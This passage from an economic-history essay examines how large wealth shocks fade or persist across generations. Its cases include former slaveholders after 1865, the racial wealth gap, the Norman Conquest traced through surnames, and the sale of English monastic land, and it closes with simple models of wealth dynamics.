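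*Slaveholder ancestry and current net worth* reports that present-day members of the US Congress whose ancestors owned 16 or more people are about five times as wealthy as members without slaveholding ancestors. The gap does not measure how much slavery added to their wealth, because the ancestors of the second group were probably much poorer in 1860. Legislators are also not typical of Americans in general.

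### Marriage and social networks

Ager and colleagues think that marriage and social connections helped the sons recover. A family that had lost its collateral could not easily borrow from a bank, but a son's father-in-law might lend him money or find him a job. In their draft, they found that slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, particularly ones that had lost less than their own.

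Some local evidence supports this too. In North Carolina, more than 60% of the owners of the new textile mills came from planter or other landed families. Edward Copelan, from a Georgia plantation family that had lost much of its wealth, started again as a clerk and became a successful merchant. However, a 1921 study of 254 Southern industrialists concluded that about 80% of the region's new wealth had come from people whose parents had not owned slaves.

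The statistical evidence on marriage is indirect. The 1900 census did not identify a wife's father, so Ager and colleagues estimated his wealth from the average for men who had daughters with the same first name, born in the same state at about the same time. This method can show whether two groups married differently on average, but not whether a father-in-law provided money or work. In the published version, they write only that marriage networks and elite connections "may have aided in recovery".

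They consider other explanations less likely. Sons also recovered in towns, where the comparison families had often owned shops or factories and presumably had just as much business sense. Skill at managing plantation labour also fits poorly, since small slaveholders' sons recovered too. Comparing families with the same surname did not change the results, which the researchers take as evidence against inherited ability, but the test is weak because two families called Smith need not be related.

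The sons' recovery may not need an explanation specific to slaveholders. In the two-layer model, children inherit underlying status rather than their parents' luck. Two families that were equally rich in 1860 probably had similar education, standing and connections, so the model predicts that their sons would end up alike even if one father had lost far more than the other. VoxEU's *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock* supports this with another test, in areas where wealthy households lost up to 40% more than equally wealthy households in adjacent counties. The sons there also caught up completely.

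### The amnesty rule of 1865

Most former slaveholders also kept their land. President Andrew Johnson initially talked of breaking up the large estates, but by 1866 land reform was no longer realistic. By 1867 the government had returned all 430,000 acres it had seized under the main wartime confiscation law.

Johnson temporarily excluded the richest Southerners from politics. In May 1865 he offered amnesty to most supporters of the defeated Confederacy but left out anyone with more than $20,000 of taxable property. Those excluded could not vote or hold office unless they obtained a personal pardon. Johnson approved nearly every application and extended amnesty to everyone in December 1868.

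Poulos compared people on either side of the $20,000 limit, much as researchers did with El Salvador's 500-hectare limit. Among 438 delegates to the conventions that wrote new state constitutions after the war, those just above the limit were 79 percentage points less likely to hold office later than those just below it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 30 to 135 points, although a drop of more than 100 is impossible. The rule therefore probably reduced officeholding, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The drop seems to have come mainly from delegates who had never held office, so the rule may have kept out rich newcomers more than it removed established politicians.

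Poulos found no effect on wealth, either among the delegates or in a larger sample of slaveholders. The slaveholders just above the limit had an estimated $14,000 more in 1870 than those just below it, but the true difference could be anything from $13,000 less to $39,000 more. The median slaveholder in the full sample had owned only about $7,000 before the war, so a large effect in either direction is possible. There was little reason to expect one, though, because the rule mostly restricted political rights, for less than four years.

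Excluding some rich individuals also did not end the political influence of slaveholders as a group. *Long Shadow of Slavery*, a study of Texas state legislators from 1860 to 1900, found that former slave owners kept a strong presence in the legislature long after abolition, where they could shape the laws that they and their former slaves lived under.

### Georgia's land lottery

In 1832, a generation before the Civil War, Georgia ran something close to an experiment in giving people wealth. It held a lottery for land taken from the Cherokee, many of whom lived there until the US government forced them out in 1838. Nearly every adult white man in the state took part, and Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that a prize was worth close to the median wealth.

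Bleakley and Ferrie's *Up from Poverty* (2013) found that winning the lottery mainly moved men from the middle of the wealth distribution to the upper part. Poor men were about as common among winners as among losers, so a windfall worth years of wages evidently did not lift the poorest out of poverty.

Bleakley and Ferrie found no benefit for the winners' sons, and the winners' grandchildren were no more likely to be literate or to attend school. The winners also had slightly more children, so any inheritance was divided among more heirs. The follow-up lasted almost fifty years, so the Civil War may have destroyed some of what the winners would have passed on, but it cannot explain why their children were no more likely to be in school in 1850, before the war.

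The lottery and emancipation both suggest that a sudden change in a father's wealth has a limited effect on his sons. Lottery winners' sons gained little, and slaveholders' sons suffered only modest harm. Land did seem to help recipients' children in Colombia, where selling a plot could pay for a move to a city with better schools and jobs. Neither Southern study can show what property would have done for people who had none of the slaveholders' other advantages. Every man in the Georgia lottery was white and could go to court to defend the land he won.

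### Freed without property

In 1860, 89% of the 4.4 million Black Americans were enslaved and could not legally own anything. Proposals to give freed families land, including "40 acres and a mule", came to almost nothing. Freedom gave people control over their own labour, which was worth a great deal but does not appear in wealth statistics.

Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wealth of Two Nations*, estimated average white and Black wealth per person from 1860 to the present.

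| Year | White wealth per dollar of Black wealth |
|---|---|
| 1860 | $56 |
| 1870 | $23 |
| 1922 | $11 |
| 1930 | $9 |
| 1950s | $7 |
| 2019 | $6 |

The loss of slaveholders' property in people accounts for only about a quarter of the fall between 1860 and 1870. The rest came from lower Southern land values and the wealth Black families acquired. Their average wealth tripled over the decade, but only from about $13 to $39 a person.

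The figures for 1860 and 1870 come from the census, and those since 1950 from household surveys. For most of the years in between, Derenoncourt and colleagues had to rely on tax records from six Southern states, which held about a quarter of all Black wealth. They estimated that Black wealth grew by a little over 5% a year from 1870 to the late 1920s. The value of Black churches' property, which they could also measure outside those states, grew at almost the same rate. An independent estimate from the time implies a ratio of 11.1 in 1900, close to their 11.4.

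These ratios compare averages, so a stock market boom that enriches a few thousand white families widens the measured gap even if the typical white family gains nothing.

### How slowly the gap closes even on equal terms

Derenoncourt and colleagues built a model in which each group's wealth grows through saving and through capital gains, meaning increases in the value of what people already own. In simplified form:

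next year's wealth = (1 + capital gains rate) × wealth + savings rate × income

In Derenoncourt and colleagues' model, white Americans would still have about three times as much wealth per person as Black Americans today, even if both groups had saved the same share of their income and earned the same rate of capital gains since emancipation. They attribute this mainly to how large the initial gap was.

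A made-up example shows why the gap closes quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a white family starts with $230 and a Black family with $10, a ratio of 23. Both save the same share of income, but the Black family earns half as much, so it saves $5 a year and the white family saves $10. The table shows the ratio of their wealth under three assumptions about capital gains.

| Years | No capital gains | 2% a year for both | 2% for the white family, 1% for the Black family |
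|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 150 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 7.8 |

The ratio falls quickly at first because even $5 is a lot to a family with only $10. Without capital gains, it then drifts towards 2, the ratio of the two incomes. Equal capital gains slow this down because they multiply both fortunes by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Unequal gains eventually outweigh the effect of saving, and the ratio starts to rise.

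The real ratio fell more slowly but followed a similar path. It dropped quickly after emancipation, stalled in the second half of the twentieth century and has risen somewhat since the 1980s. The effect of slavery on wealth thus first faded, then lasted, and may now be compounding.

### Why one gap closed and the other did not

Taking logarithms puts the two gaps on the same scale, because halving a ratio then always counts as the same amount of progress. In 1900, the sons of the largest slaveholders still had about 27% of the relative loss that the 1870 census recorded for their fathers. About 57% of the 1870 gap between white and Black wealth remained in 2019, which means that about 89% of it persisted from each generation to the next, over five generations. The slaveholders' figure is probably too low, because it compares actual wealth with an occupational score, but that is unlikely to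 explain the whole difference.

Much of the difference comes from the groups being compared. Former slaveholders had a temporary setback in measured wealth in 1870. They had lost one kind of property but still had land, schooling, and relatives who could help, and their sons caught up with white families that had the same advantages. Most freed people had no property after generations without the chance to build up wealth or schooling, and many Southern states had made it illegal to teach them to read.

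Starting wealth explains only part of today's gap, since the model gives a ratio of 3 on equal terms and the actual ratio is 6. Black Southerners also suffered many further losses. After the war, planters lobbied for vagrancy laws, which let officials arrest people without work, and for laws against luring workers away from their employers. Other laws gave landlords first claim on a tenant's crop. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups terrorized Black workers. From the 1890s, Southern states passed the Jim Crow laws, which enforced segregation and helped exclude most Black citizens from voting.

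Repeated losses of this kind can keep a gap open even if the effect of each one fades. *Jim Crow and Black Economic Progress after Slavery* (2024) traced Black families through the censuses and found that those freed in states with harsher Jim Crow regimes made less economic progress in the long run. Families also lost property they already owned. Derenoncourt and colleagues cite an estimate that Black farmers' loss of land between 1920 and 2017 cost them the equivalent of $326 billion today.

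The same laws probably helped the planters recover by keeping labour cheap and tenants in debt. If so, some of the planters' recovery came at the expense of the people they had once owned. Ager and colleagues suggest that close ties among former slaveholders made it easier to lobby for such laws, but nobody has measured how much the laws contributed to the sons' recovery.

Schooling helped Black families less than it might have, because Black schools received far less money than white ones and literate Black workers still could not get many of the better jobs. The literacy gap narrowed fastest in the decades after emancipation, but the income gap narrowed fastest much later, during the Second World War and the civil rights era. The wealth gap also narrowed faster between the 1960s and the 1980s than the equal-terms model predicts, after Black activists and new civil rights laws had ended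 Jim Crow.

Land would probably have helped freed families. After the war, the Cherokee Nation, which the United States had driven west from Georgia and neighbouring states, made land available to the people it had enslaved. A study cited by Derenoncourt and colleagues found that the racial wealth gap there became smaller than in the rest of the South. Another study they cite calculated that even 40 acres and a mule for every freed family would at best have raised Black wealth per person to half the white level. A one-time grant of land could have made a large difference, but it would not have made up for lower wages and discriminatory laws.

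Since the 1980s, the main obstacle to closing the wealth gap between Black and white Americans has been the difference in what they own. Black households have nearly two-thirds of their wealth in housing and very little in shares, and share prices have risen five times as much as house prices since 1950. Black incomes have also stopped catching up with white incomes. Derenoncourt and colleagues calculate that the wealth gap will keep growing if these conditions continue.

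## England: the Norman Conquest and the sale of the monasteries' land

England provides the longest test of whether seizing land has lasting effects, because its records go back more than nine centuries. After invading in 1066, William of Normandy gave most of the country's estates to his followers. From 1536 Henry VIII took the monasteries' land, and the Crown sold most of it. To study the long-run effects, researchers have tracked surnames since the Conquest and places since the monasteries lost their land.

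### Landowners in 1066 and 1086

In 1086 William's officials recorded who held nearly every estate south of the River Tees, both then and just before the Conquest. Baxter and Lewis, in *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*, used this survey, Domesday Book, to match about 29,000 pieces of property to their holders. By their provisional count, people who had lived in England before the Conquest, including some early Norman settlers, held only about 8% of landed wealth in 1086. The historian Hugh Thomas had earlier estimated the English share at 4%.

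The Conquest also changed the shape of the distribution.

| Holders, by yearly income from land | Share of total, 1066 | Share of total, 1086 |
|---|---|---|
| The king | 12% | 21% |
| Others with £750 or more | 14% | 7% |
| £100–750 | 28% | 34% |
| £1–100 | 36% | 35% |
| Under £1, or unnamed | 10% | 2% |

The king gained at the expense of the greatest lords, which made him harder to challenge. The number of small landholders fell from about 34,000 to a few thousand. Most of the original small landholders survived, but probably as peasants dependent on a lord. The figures for 1086 are less certain because they are calculated as if tenants kept all the income from land they held from someone else.

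### Measuring status with surnames

No family tree connects more than a few of William's followers to people alive today, but surnames have passed from father to child since the Middle Ages. Clark and Cummins (2014), in *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012*, collected the names of students at Oxford and Cambridge, which were England's only universities until 1832 and have usually taken about 1% of each generation. They then calculated

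relative representation = surnames' share of students ÷ surnames' share of the population

A relative representation of 1 means that people with a given group of surnames attend the two universities as often as anyone else. One group consists of surnames that appeared there in 1800–29 and had 500 or fewer holders in the 1881 census. In 1860–89 these surnames made up 8.2% of students and 1.15% of the population, a relative representation of 7.1.

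Clark and Cummins turn such figures into a persistence rate by assuming that status follows a bell curve and that the universities take the people at the very top. In 1860–89, about 0.5% of all young people attended, but nearly 4% of those with the rare surnames did. Under these assumptions, that difference would put the rare-surname group's average status about 0.76 standard deviations above the general average.

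| Students of | Relative representation | Implied average status (standard deviations above the population) |
|---|---|---|
| 1860–89 | 7.1 | 0.76 |
| 1890–1919 | 4.7 | 0.58 |
| 1920–49 | 3.1 | 0.43 |
| 1950–79 | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| 1980–2009 | 1.6 | 0.19 |

The advantage shrinks by roughly a quarter in each thirty-year generation, with a persistence rate of 0.73 best fitting the whole series. Clark and Cummins conclude that mass schooling, student grants and higher taxes did not speed up mobility. The evidence for this is weaker after 1950, because the group was by then so close to the average that small errors greatly change the estimated rate.

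### How long the Norman advantage lasted

For the Conquest, Clark and Cummins chose surnames of Domesday landlords that came from places in Normandy, Brittany or Flanders, such as Darcy, Neville and Percy. These names were still slightly but detectably overrepresented at Oxford and Cambridge in 2010–12. Their decline fits a persistence rate of 0.93 per generation. At that rate, an advantage halves in about 9.6 generations (ln(0.5)/ln(0.93)), or roughly 290 years, and about a tenth of the advantage of 1086 would remain today.

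| Surnames | Persistence rate | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Norman landlords, whole period | 0.93 | 290 |
| Norman landlords, since 1800 | 0.82 | 105 |
| Wealthy landholders of 1236–99 | 0.90 | 200 |
| Names from English places, such as Atherton | 0.83 | 110 |
| Rare surnames of students in 1800–29 | 0.73 | 65 |

The rate of 0.93 is probably too high, because families that rose in status may have adopted aristocratic names. Well-off families had fewer children than others between 1880 and 1960, so their surnames should have become rarer. Names from English places lost 20% of their population share between 1881 and 2002, but Norman names lost only 6%. Clark and Cummins therefore prefer the rate from English place names, 0.83, for the years before 1800, and 0.73 for the years since. At those rates, only about a thousandth of the Norman advantage would be left.

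Even with a correct rate, we could not tell how much the seized land helped the Normans keep their position. Many of William's followers were already lords in Normandy and might have stayed prominent there without invading England. Wealthy thirteenth-century landholders kept their position almost as well as the Normans, which suggests that medieval elites generally declined slowly, however they had acquired their land.

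### Do surnames exaggerate persistence?

Studies that link English parents directly to their children usually find correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 in income or education, well below Clark and Cummins's rates. Clark and Cummins explain the difference with the two-layer model, in which luck cancels out across a large group, so surname averages measure underlying status.

*Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data* (Torche and Corvalan, 2022) argues that persistence between surname groups cannot be compared with persistence between individuals. Suppose that people called Attwell live in a rich region, people called Birtle live in a poor one, and neither group ever moves. Suppose also that within each region, children's income is unrelated to their parents' income. The gap in average income between the two groups will never close, even though parents pass on only their location. Discrimination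 against an ethnic minority in every generation would produce the same pattern.

The economist Gary Solon, whom Kling quotes in *Gary Solon on Gregory Clark*, points out that other studies of group averages, including some that use surnames, often find much lower persistence. One of these studies, by Raj Chetty and others, used American tax records. According to a summary by the economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti, it found almost the same persistence when it grouped people by rare surnames as when it linked parents to children, but higher persistence when it grouped them by very common surnames. Clark's argument could explain the higher estimate, because averaging across more people removes more of the effect of luck. Ethnicity could also explain it, because common surnames in the United States are more likely to indicate an ethnic group.

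Clark and Cummins had already answered a different objection, that Oxford and Cambridge were a club for a few old families. They looked at whether people left an estate large enough to go through probate, the legal process for settling a will. Only 15% of adults did in 1858–89, but 47% did by 1950–66, so this measure covers far more than the elite. The persistence rate was 0.78, which is evidence against the club explanation. It reveals little about large fortunes, because an estate just above the minimum counted the same as an enormous one. Nor does it resolve Torche and Corvalan's objection, since people in a rich region would also be more likely to leave estates large enough for probate.

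Clark's claim that one rate applies everywhere is harder to defend. Corak (2014), in *Social mobility, fixed forever?*, praises his work for tracing status over centuries but notes that the link between parents' and children's earnings varies between countries and sometimes over time. Clark and Cummins's own results also vary, since surnames with 2,001 to 5,000 holders that were missing from the universities in 1800–29 moved up towards the average at a rate of 0.64, faster than the elite names moved down.

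### Florence without a conquest

Florence shows how much persistence to expect over centuries without a seizure on the Norman scale. The city went through wars and changes of government, but no revolution overturned its whole social hierarchy. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched surnames in a 1427 tax census with those of about 52,000 Florentine taxpayers in 2011. They found that descendants of families at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5% more today than descendants of families at the 10th. For property wealth, the difference is 12%.

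These effects are too small to predict much. Ancestors' earnings explain 0.7% of the differences in average earnings between surnames today, and ancestors' wealth explains 1.8% of the differences in average wealth. They would explain even less of the differences between individuals. One of the five surnames with the lowest earnings in 2011 had belonged mainly to doctors in 1427.

Many people with an old Florentine surname do not descend from the 1427 taxpayers who had it, which probably makes the estimates too low. But the result is unlikely to be a coincidence, because when Barone and Mocetti randomly shuffled the modern surnames a million times, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one.

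A constant persistence rate of 0.85 per generation would produce the link in earnings over nineteen generations. Surnames explained much more of the variation in incomes in 1427 than in 2005, so Barone and Mocetti think the rate was higher before industrialization and has since fallen to about 0.5. This contradicts Clark and Cummins's view that schooling and taxes have made little difference, although Barone and Mocetti did not test what caused the change. Either way, 0.85 is close to the 0.83 for English place names, so an advantage can remain faintly detectable for centuries even if it did not begin with a conquest.

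### The monasteries' land

In the 1530s England's monasteries held perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the country's land. Henry VIII closed them between 1536 and 1540, after breaking with the Pope, and took their property. He needed money for wars with France and Scotland, so the Crown had disposed of more than half of the land by his death in 1547. The buyers included courtiers, royal officials, lawyers and merchants, but many were local gentry, landowners who ranked below the nobility.

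Most buyers paid a substantial price, commonly twenty times the yearly rent, so they got less of a gift than William's followers or the Russian bankers of the 1990s. Much of their gain came over the following century, as food prices and rents rose. They also had enough power to keep what they had bought. When Henry's daughter Mary restored Catholicism in the 1550s, Parliament would accept the Pope's authority again only if the new owners could keep the land, and the Pope's representative agreed.

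*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2021) tested whether the sales changed the places where the monasteries had held land. Monastic land had been relatively free of feudal tenures, the customary rights and duties that made other land hard to reorganize, but the monasteries could not sell it. After the sales, buyers could change how the land was farmed and sell it again. Feudal tenures survived on much of the other land until the twentieth century.

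Heldring and colleagues found that the parishes affected by the sales came to have more gentry, more agricultural innovation, higher yields, more people working outside farming and, eventually, more industry. More productive farms probably needed fewer workers per bushel, which freed people for other work, so the effect on these places may have grown for centuries. The main difficulty in comparing parishes is that monks chose where to settle. Many abbeys stood by rivers or on good sheep pasture, which also suited textile mills, so the comparison has to allow for such differences.

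As with Russia's districts, a lasting effect on places does not show that the same families stayed rich. The Russells, later Dukes of Bedford, acquired Woburn Abbey in 1547 and still own it. The Byrons bought Newstead Abbey in 1540, but the poet Lord Byron sold it when he was in debt. Nobody has traced enough of the buyers to say which outcome was more common. The previous owners have no descendants to trace, because they were religious houses rather than individual monks and nuns.

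### What someone in 1100 could have predicted

Suppose that William's followers had an average status 2 standard deviations above everyone else's in 1086. At a persistence rate of 0.93, people with their surnames would now average 0.2 standard deviations above the rest, putting the typical one at about the 58th percentile. At the rates Clark and Cummins prefer, the typical one would be indistinguishable from anyone else. Someone in 1100 could therefore have guessed slightly better than chance which surnames would do well today, but could hardly have predicted anything about a particular person.

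Surnames also follow only one line of descent. Thirty generations back, a family tree has about a billion places, while England had roughly two million people. Almost everyone with long English ancestry must therefore descend from both the conquerors and the people they dispossessed, whatever their surname.

Knowing who owned which land would not have helped much either. The Grosvenor family, who claim a Norman ancestor, owe much of their fortune to Mayfair and Belgravia in London. In 1100 these areas were farmland and marsh, and most of the land belonged to Westminster Abbey. Henry VIII took it in 1536, and the Grosvenors acquired it through a marriage in 1677, before London grew over it.

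This evidence on families fits Christiano's remark that wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. But an effect can be large without being predictable. If Heldring and colleagues are right, Henry's need for money helped determine which parishes industrialized three centuries later, and neither he nor the buyers could have foreseen that.

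## Why some effects faded, some lasted and some grew

The table compares fourteen redistributive shocks in twelve countries. For each shock, it lists what people lost, what they kept and who made the rules afterwards.

| Case | What people lost | What they kept | Who wrote the rules afterwards | Effect on shape | Effect on holders | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1947–76 | Land, businesses, access to schools | Teaching at home, work habits, clans | Communist Party | Land levelled; private wealth very unequal again by 2015 | Landlords' grandchildren earn more than average; so do Party families | Good for villagers, poor for the very rich |
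| Russia, 1917 | Land, banks, factories | Schooling, professional skills | Communist Party | Top income share low until 1991 | Educated townspeople kept some standing | Moderate for the middle, poor for the top |
| Russia, 1990s | Savings, public ownership | Officials' careers and contacts | Yeltsin's government and its backers, then Putin | Much more unequal | Most big owners kept wealth but lost influence | Good for shape, too early for generations |
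| Peru, 1969–80 | Nearly all large estates | Unknown | The army | Land more equal | Owners' families untraced; recipients' children had less schooling | Good for land, poor for owners |
| Colombia, 1968–72 | A few estates, mostly through sales | Most large estates | Landowners and the main parties | Little change | Recipients' children did better | Moderate |
| El Salvador, 1980 | The largest estates | Estates under 500 hectares | A military government, then opponents of further reform | Largest private holdings mostly gone | Unknown | Poor for families |
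| Mexico, 1917–40 | Most haciendas | Urban businesses, education, marriages | The revolutionary party | Land still more equal | Some old families recovered; politicians grew rich | Good for land, poor for families |
| Cuba, 1959–68 | Nearly all productive property | Education, assets abroad | Communist Party and army | No wealth data | Officers control companies they do not own | Poor |
| Nicaragua, 1979–90 | Many large estates | Family ties on both sides | Sandinistas, Chamorro, then Ortega | Unknown | Some old families stayed prominent; the Ortegas rose | Poor |
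| Chile, 1967–90 | Estates and companies, some later returned | Education, connections | Pinochet, then elected governments | Haciendas did not return | Old surnames still near the top, beside new business groups | Moderate |
| Germany, 1914–52 | Savings, share values, part of all large fortunes | Companies, skills | An elected parliament (in the West) | Top 1% wealth share roughly halved | Most of the richest families dropped out; a few grew richer | Good for shape, moderate for holders |
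| American South, 1865 | Property in enslaved people | Land, schooling, marriage networks | Planters and their allies, after a short interval | White wealth more equal | Slaveholders' sons mostly recovered; freed families' descendants still behind | Good |
| England, 1066 | Nearly all English lords' land | Very little | The king and his followers | More land for the king, fewer small owners | Norman surnames faded over centuries | Moderate |
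| England, 1536–47 | Monasteries' land | Nothing to pass on | A Parliament that protected the buyers | More gentry | Buyers' families mostly untraced | Moderate for places |

What families kept seems to best explain which ones recovered. Landlords' grandchildren in China and slaveholders' sons in the American South had lost property, but they could still draw on their relatives and what their parents had taught them. The rules made afterwards seem to better explain how evenly land and wealth were distributed. Mexico banned land sales, and its farmland stayed in small plots, while Russia let insiders buy companies cheaply and became one of the more unequal countries in Europe. In the South, the rules affected both who recovered and how unequal the region was, because laws that favoured planters also held back the people they had enslaved.

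Fourteen cases are too few to separate these explanations properly, and the cases are unusually dramatic. Anyone who already knows how a reform turned out can also usually find a rule to credit or blame for the outcome.

### What wears an advantage down

Inheritance often divides a fortune, but how much this reduces each new couple's wealth depends heavily on whom the children marry. Suppose a couple worth 100 leaves 50 to each of two children. If both children marry people who also inherit 50, each new couple is as rich as the old one. If the spouses inherit only 10, each new couple has 60. In China, Germany and the American South, members of the old elite tended to marry within their own group.

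Heirs may also manage a founder's company badly or have no interest in it. In the two-layer model, an exceptional founder will usually have less exceptional children.

Spending probably matters more than either. *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (Blanchet, 2022) estimated how much each force raised or lowered the average wealth of the richest 1% of Americans between 1979 and 2019.

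| Force | Effect on the top 1%'s average wealth, per year |
|---|---|
| Consumption | −11.8% |
| Births and deaths | −1.8% |
| Marriage and divorce | about 0 |
| Capital gains | +1.0% |
| Inheritance | +1.1% |
| Earnings from work | +2.2% |
| Income from capital | +4.5% |
| Mobility | +9.0% |
| Total growth, after inflation | +4.2% |

For people already in the top 1%, income and capital gains came to 7.7% of wealth a year and consumption to 11.8%, so on average they were running down their fortunes by about 4% a year. Their individual advantages were fading, but the group still became richer and wealth more concentrated, because people whose wealth had jumped replaced people whose wealth had dropped (the mobility row).

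These figures are indirect estimates. Blanchet had yearly snapshots of the distribution rather than records of the same people over time, and calculated consumption as whatever the other forces left unexplained. The data also assign everyone the same capital gain on the same type of asset, so someone whose shares did unusually well would appear to have spent very little. Surveys that follow the same people over time give the estimates some support. In one, the top 1% consumed about 12% of their wealth a year, compared with 9% in Blanchet's model when each person counts equally.

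Taxes also reduce fortunes, but their effect depends on how often they are levied. Blanchet calculated that even a 100% tax on estates above $100,000 would reduce the top 1% share by only 1.5 percentage points in the long run. An estate tax applies once a generation, so new fortunes have decades to form, whereas an annual tax reduces them as they grow. *A Statistical Model of Inequality* (Fernholz, 2018) estimates that taxing the wealth of the richest 1% of households at 1–2% a year could return American inequality to roughly its 1970s level. This assumes that the 2012 distribution was otherwise stable and that nobody avoids the tax or changes how much they save.

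### What makes an advantage grow

Larger fortunes often earn higher returns. Blanchet cites studies that found this in Sweden and Norway. One likely reason is that wealthy people hold more shares and other risky assets, which pay more on average. If two families spend the same fraction of their wealth but one family's fortune grows 1 percentage point faster each year, its wealth relative to the other's rises about 1.6-fold in 50 years (1.01⁵⁰) and 2.7-fold in 100.

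Over a thirty-year generation, one extra percentage point of annual return multiplies relative wealth by 1.35. If the other forces alone would leave a family with 0.75 of its initial advantage, the extra return raises that to 0.75 × 1.35, or about 1.01. An effect that would have halved every seventy years then lasts, and with two extra points it would compound.

Rates of return may rise with wealth but level off among the very rich. Astuti followed 53 Italian billionaire households and found almost no correlation between the size of a fortune and its rate of return.

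At the other end of the distribution, poor families can miss out on good investments because they cannot afford the minimum outlay and cannot borrow the money. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in rural Bangladesh, where a large randomized programme gave cows to people in extreme poverty. It followed 6,000 households for 11 years. Households that started above a certain level of assets accumulated more and moved into better occupations, while those below it fell back.

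The size of a transfer can determine whether its effect fades or lasts. Suppose the threshold is 100 and a family owns 30. A gift of 60 raises the family's wealth to 90, and after a few years it is poor again. A gift of 80, which is only a third larger, raises its wealth to 110, and that wealth keeps growing.

Balboni and colleagues also estimated that almost all the recipients had been doing work that did not suit their abilities, and that the gains from correcting this would far exceed the programme's cost. The lottery decided which households received cows but not what they already owned, so families that ended up above the threshold may have differed from the others in more than wealth. Two of the researchers, Ghatak and Heil, say it is not yet known whether the findings apply to cities or to programmes with other designs.

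Thresholds may help explain why land benefited the next generation in Colombia, where a plot was a large gain for a sharecropper. They explain the results of Georgia's land lottery less well. Most entrants may already have been above any threshold, which would explain why winners' sons gained nothing, but the poorest winners do not seem to have escaped poverty either.

A transfer that lifts a family over a threshold can have a lasting effect that does not compound. The family might move from casual labour to keeping livestock, for example, and then stay at that higher level.

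### The wealth equation

Economists often combine these forces in one equation:

w(t+1) = a(t) · w(t) + b(t)

Here w(t) is a family's wealth in period t, relative to average income. The multiplier a(t) covers everything that changes wealth in proportion to its size, such as returns, wealth taxes and the share the family spends. The term b(t) is what the family adds from other sources, mainly work.

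If a is always 0.75 and b is always 25, every family's wealth moves towards 100, because 0.75 × 100 + 25 = 100. A family that starts at 500 is 400 above that level, then 300, then 225. Each gap is 0.75 times the one before, so the multiplier a is the persistence rate.

In reality a varies between families and from year to year, and luck can then make most families poorer even as average wealth rises. Suppose a is 1.5 in good periods and 0.6 in bad ones, with equal odds. Of four families that start with 100, typically one will have two good periods and reach 225, two will have one good and one bad period and end with 90, and one will have two bad periods and fall to 36. Average wealth has risen to about 110, but three of the four families are poorer.

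The distribution settles into a stable shape only if the average of ln a(t) among the rich is below 0, which means that a typical large fortune shrinks relative to incomes. Average wealth also settles only if the average of a(t) itself is below 1, which is harder to satisfy. In the example, the average of ln a is −0.05 but the average of a is 1.05, so the typical large fortune shrinks while a few lucky ones grow so large that average wealth and inequality keep rising. If the average of ln a is above 0, typical large fortunes also grow relative to incomes and no stable distribution exists.

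Astuti tested both conditions on Italian data, allowing for deaths among the rich. The typical billionaire fortune shrank by about 0.6% a year after inflation, which meets the condition for a stable distribution. But returns varied so much that the average fortune grew by about 3.6% a year, three times the limit for a stable average. Astuti concludes that Italian wealth inequality will keep rising unless something changes.

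Blanchet concludes instead that the top 1% share in the United States would level off at 37–38% if conditions stayed as they were in 2019. Much of the disagreement comes from different figures for how much the rich spend. Astuti extrapolates from a household survey and assumes that the very rich spend at most about 0.4% of their wealth a year, a small fraction of Blanchet's estimate for the top 1%. Both could be right about different people, because Blanchet's estimates stop at fortunes of roughly $160 million, while Astuti uses billionaires' returns.

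Using American data up to 2012, Fernholz found that the distribution of wealth might be unstable and splitting in two, with a tiny minority on course to hold all the wealth eventually. He did not expect this to happen, because something in the economy or in politics would probably change first.

### How long adjustment takes

A shock can change the distribution of wealth overnight, as Germany's 1948 currency reform did. Ordinary saving, spending and luck may then take generations to return it to its old shape or bring it to a new stable one.

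*The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) calculates the speed of this process for American incomes, using a standard model in which incomes grow or shrink at random over a thirty-year career. In this model, after a change in the economy, the distribution as a whole takes about 20 years to move halfway to its new shape. Average income takes about 40 years to move halfway to its new level, and measures that give the most weight to the very top take up to 100. The top changes most slowly because people need time to reach it.

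Their mathematics also applies to wealth. In the simplest version, without deaths, the speed of adjustment is

λ = σ² / (8η²)

where σ is the typical yearly swing in a person's wealth, η measures inequality at the top, and the time to cover half the distance is ln(2)/λ. In the United States today η is about 0.67, which means that the richest 0.1% own nearly half of what the top 1% own.

| Typical yearly swing in wealth | Time to cover half the distance |
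|---|---|
| 10% | about 250 years |
| 20% | about 60 years |
| 40% | about 15 years |

Blanchet's estimate of American wealth mobility corresponds to the 40% row. Large swings in wealth between families speed up adjustment, and Blanchet argues that earlier models adjusted too slowly because they underestimated those swings. Even 15 years is an average across the whole distribution, and the top takes longer. *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026) simulated introducing a wealth tax at three rates and found that the distribution moved less than a quarter of the way to its new shape in four to eight years.

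The effects lasted much longer in Astuti's simulation, which gave randomly chosen households in a stable Italian economy 1,000 times the average wealth. Inequality took more than 200 years to return to its old level, and the enriched households stayed ahead as a group for more than 300. These times are long mostly because the windfall was so large and Astuti assumed low spending. Fortunes earned no returns in the simulation, which should have made them fade faster. Each year 2% of the enriched households die and the rest spend 0.4% of their wealth, so the group's fortune shrinks by about 2.4%. At that rate, a fortune of 1,000 times the average takes about 290 years to fall to the average.

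An effect that fades slowly is hard to tell from one that lasts. If an effect halves every 100 years, 81% of it remains after 30 years and 66% after 60, and few historical records are precise enough to distinguish 81% from 100%.

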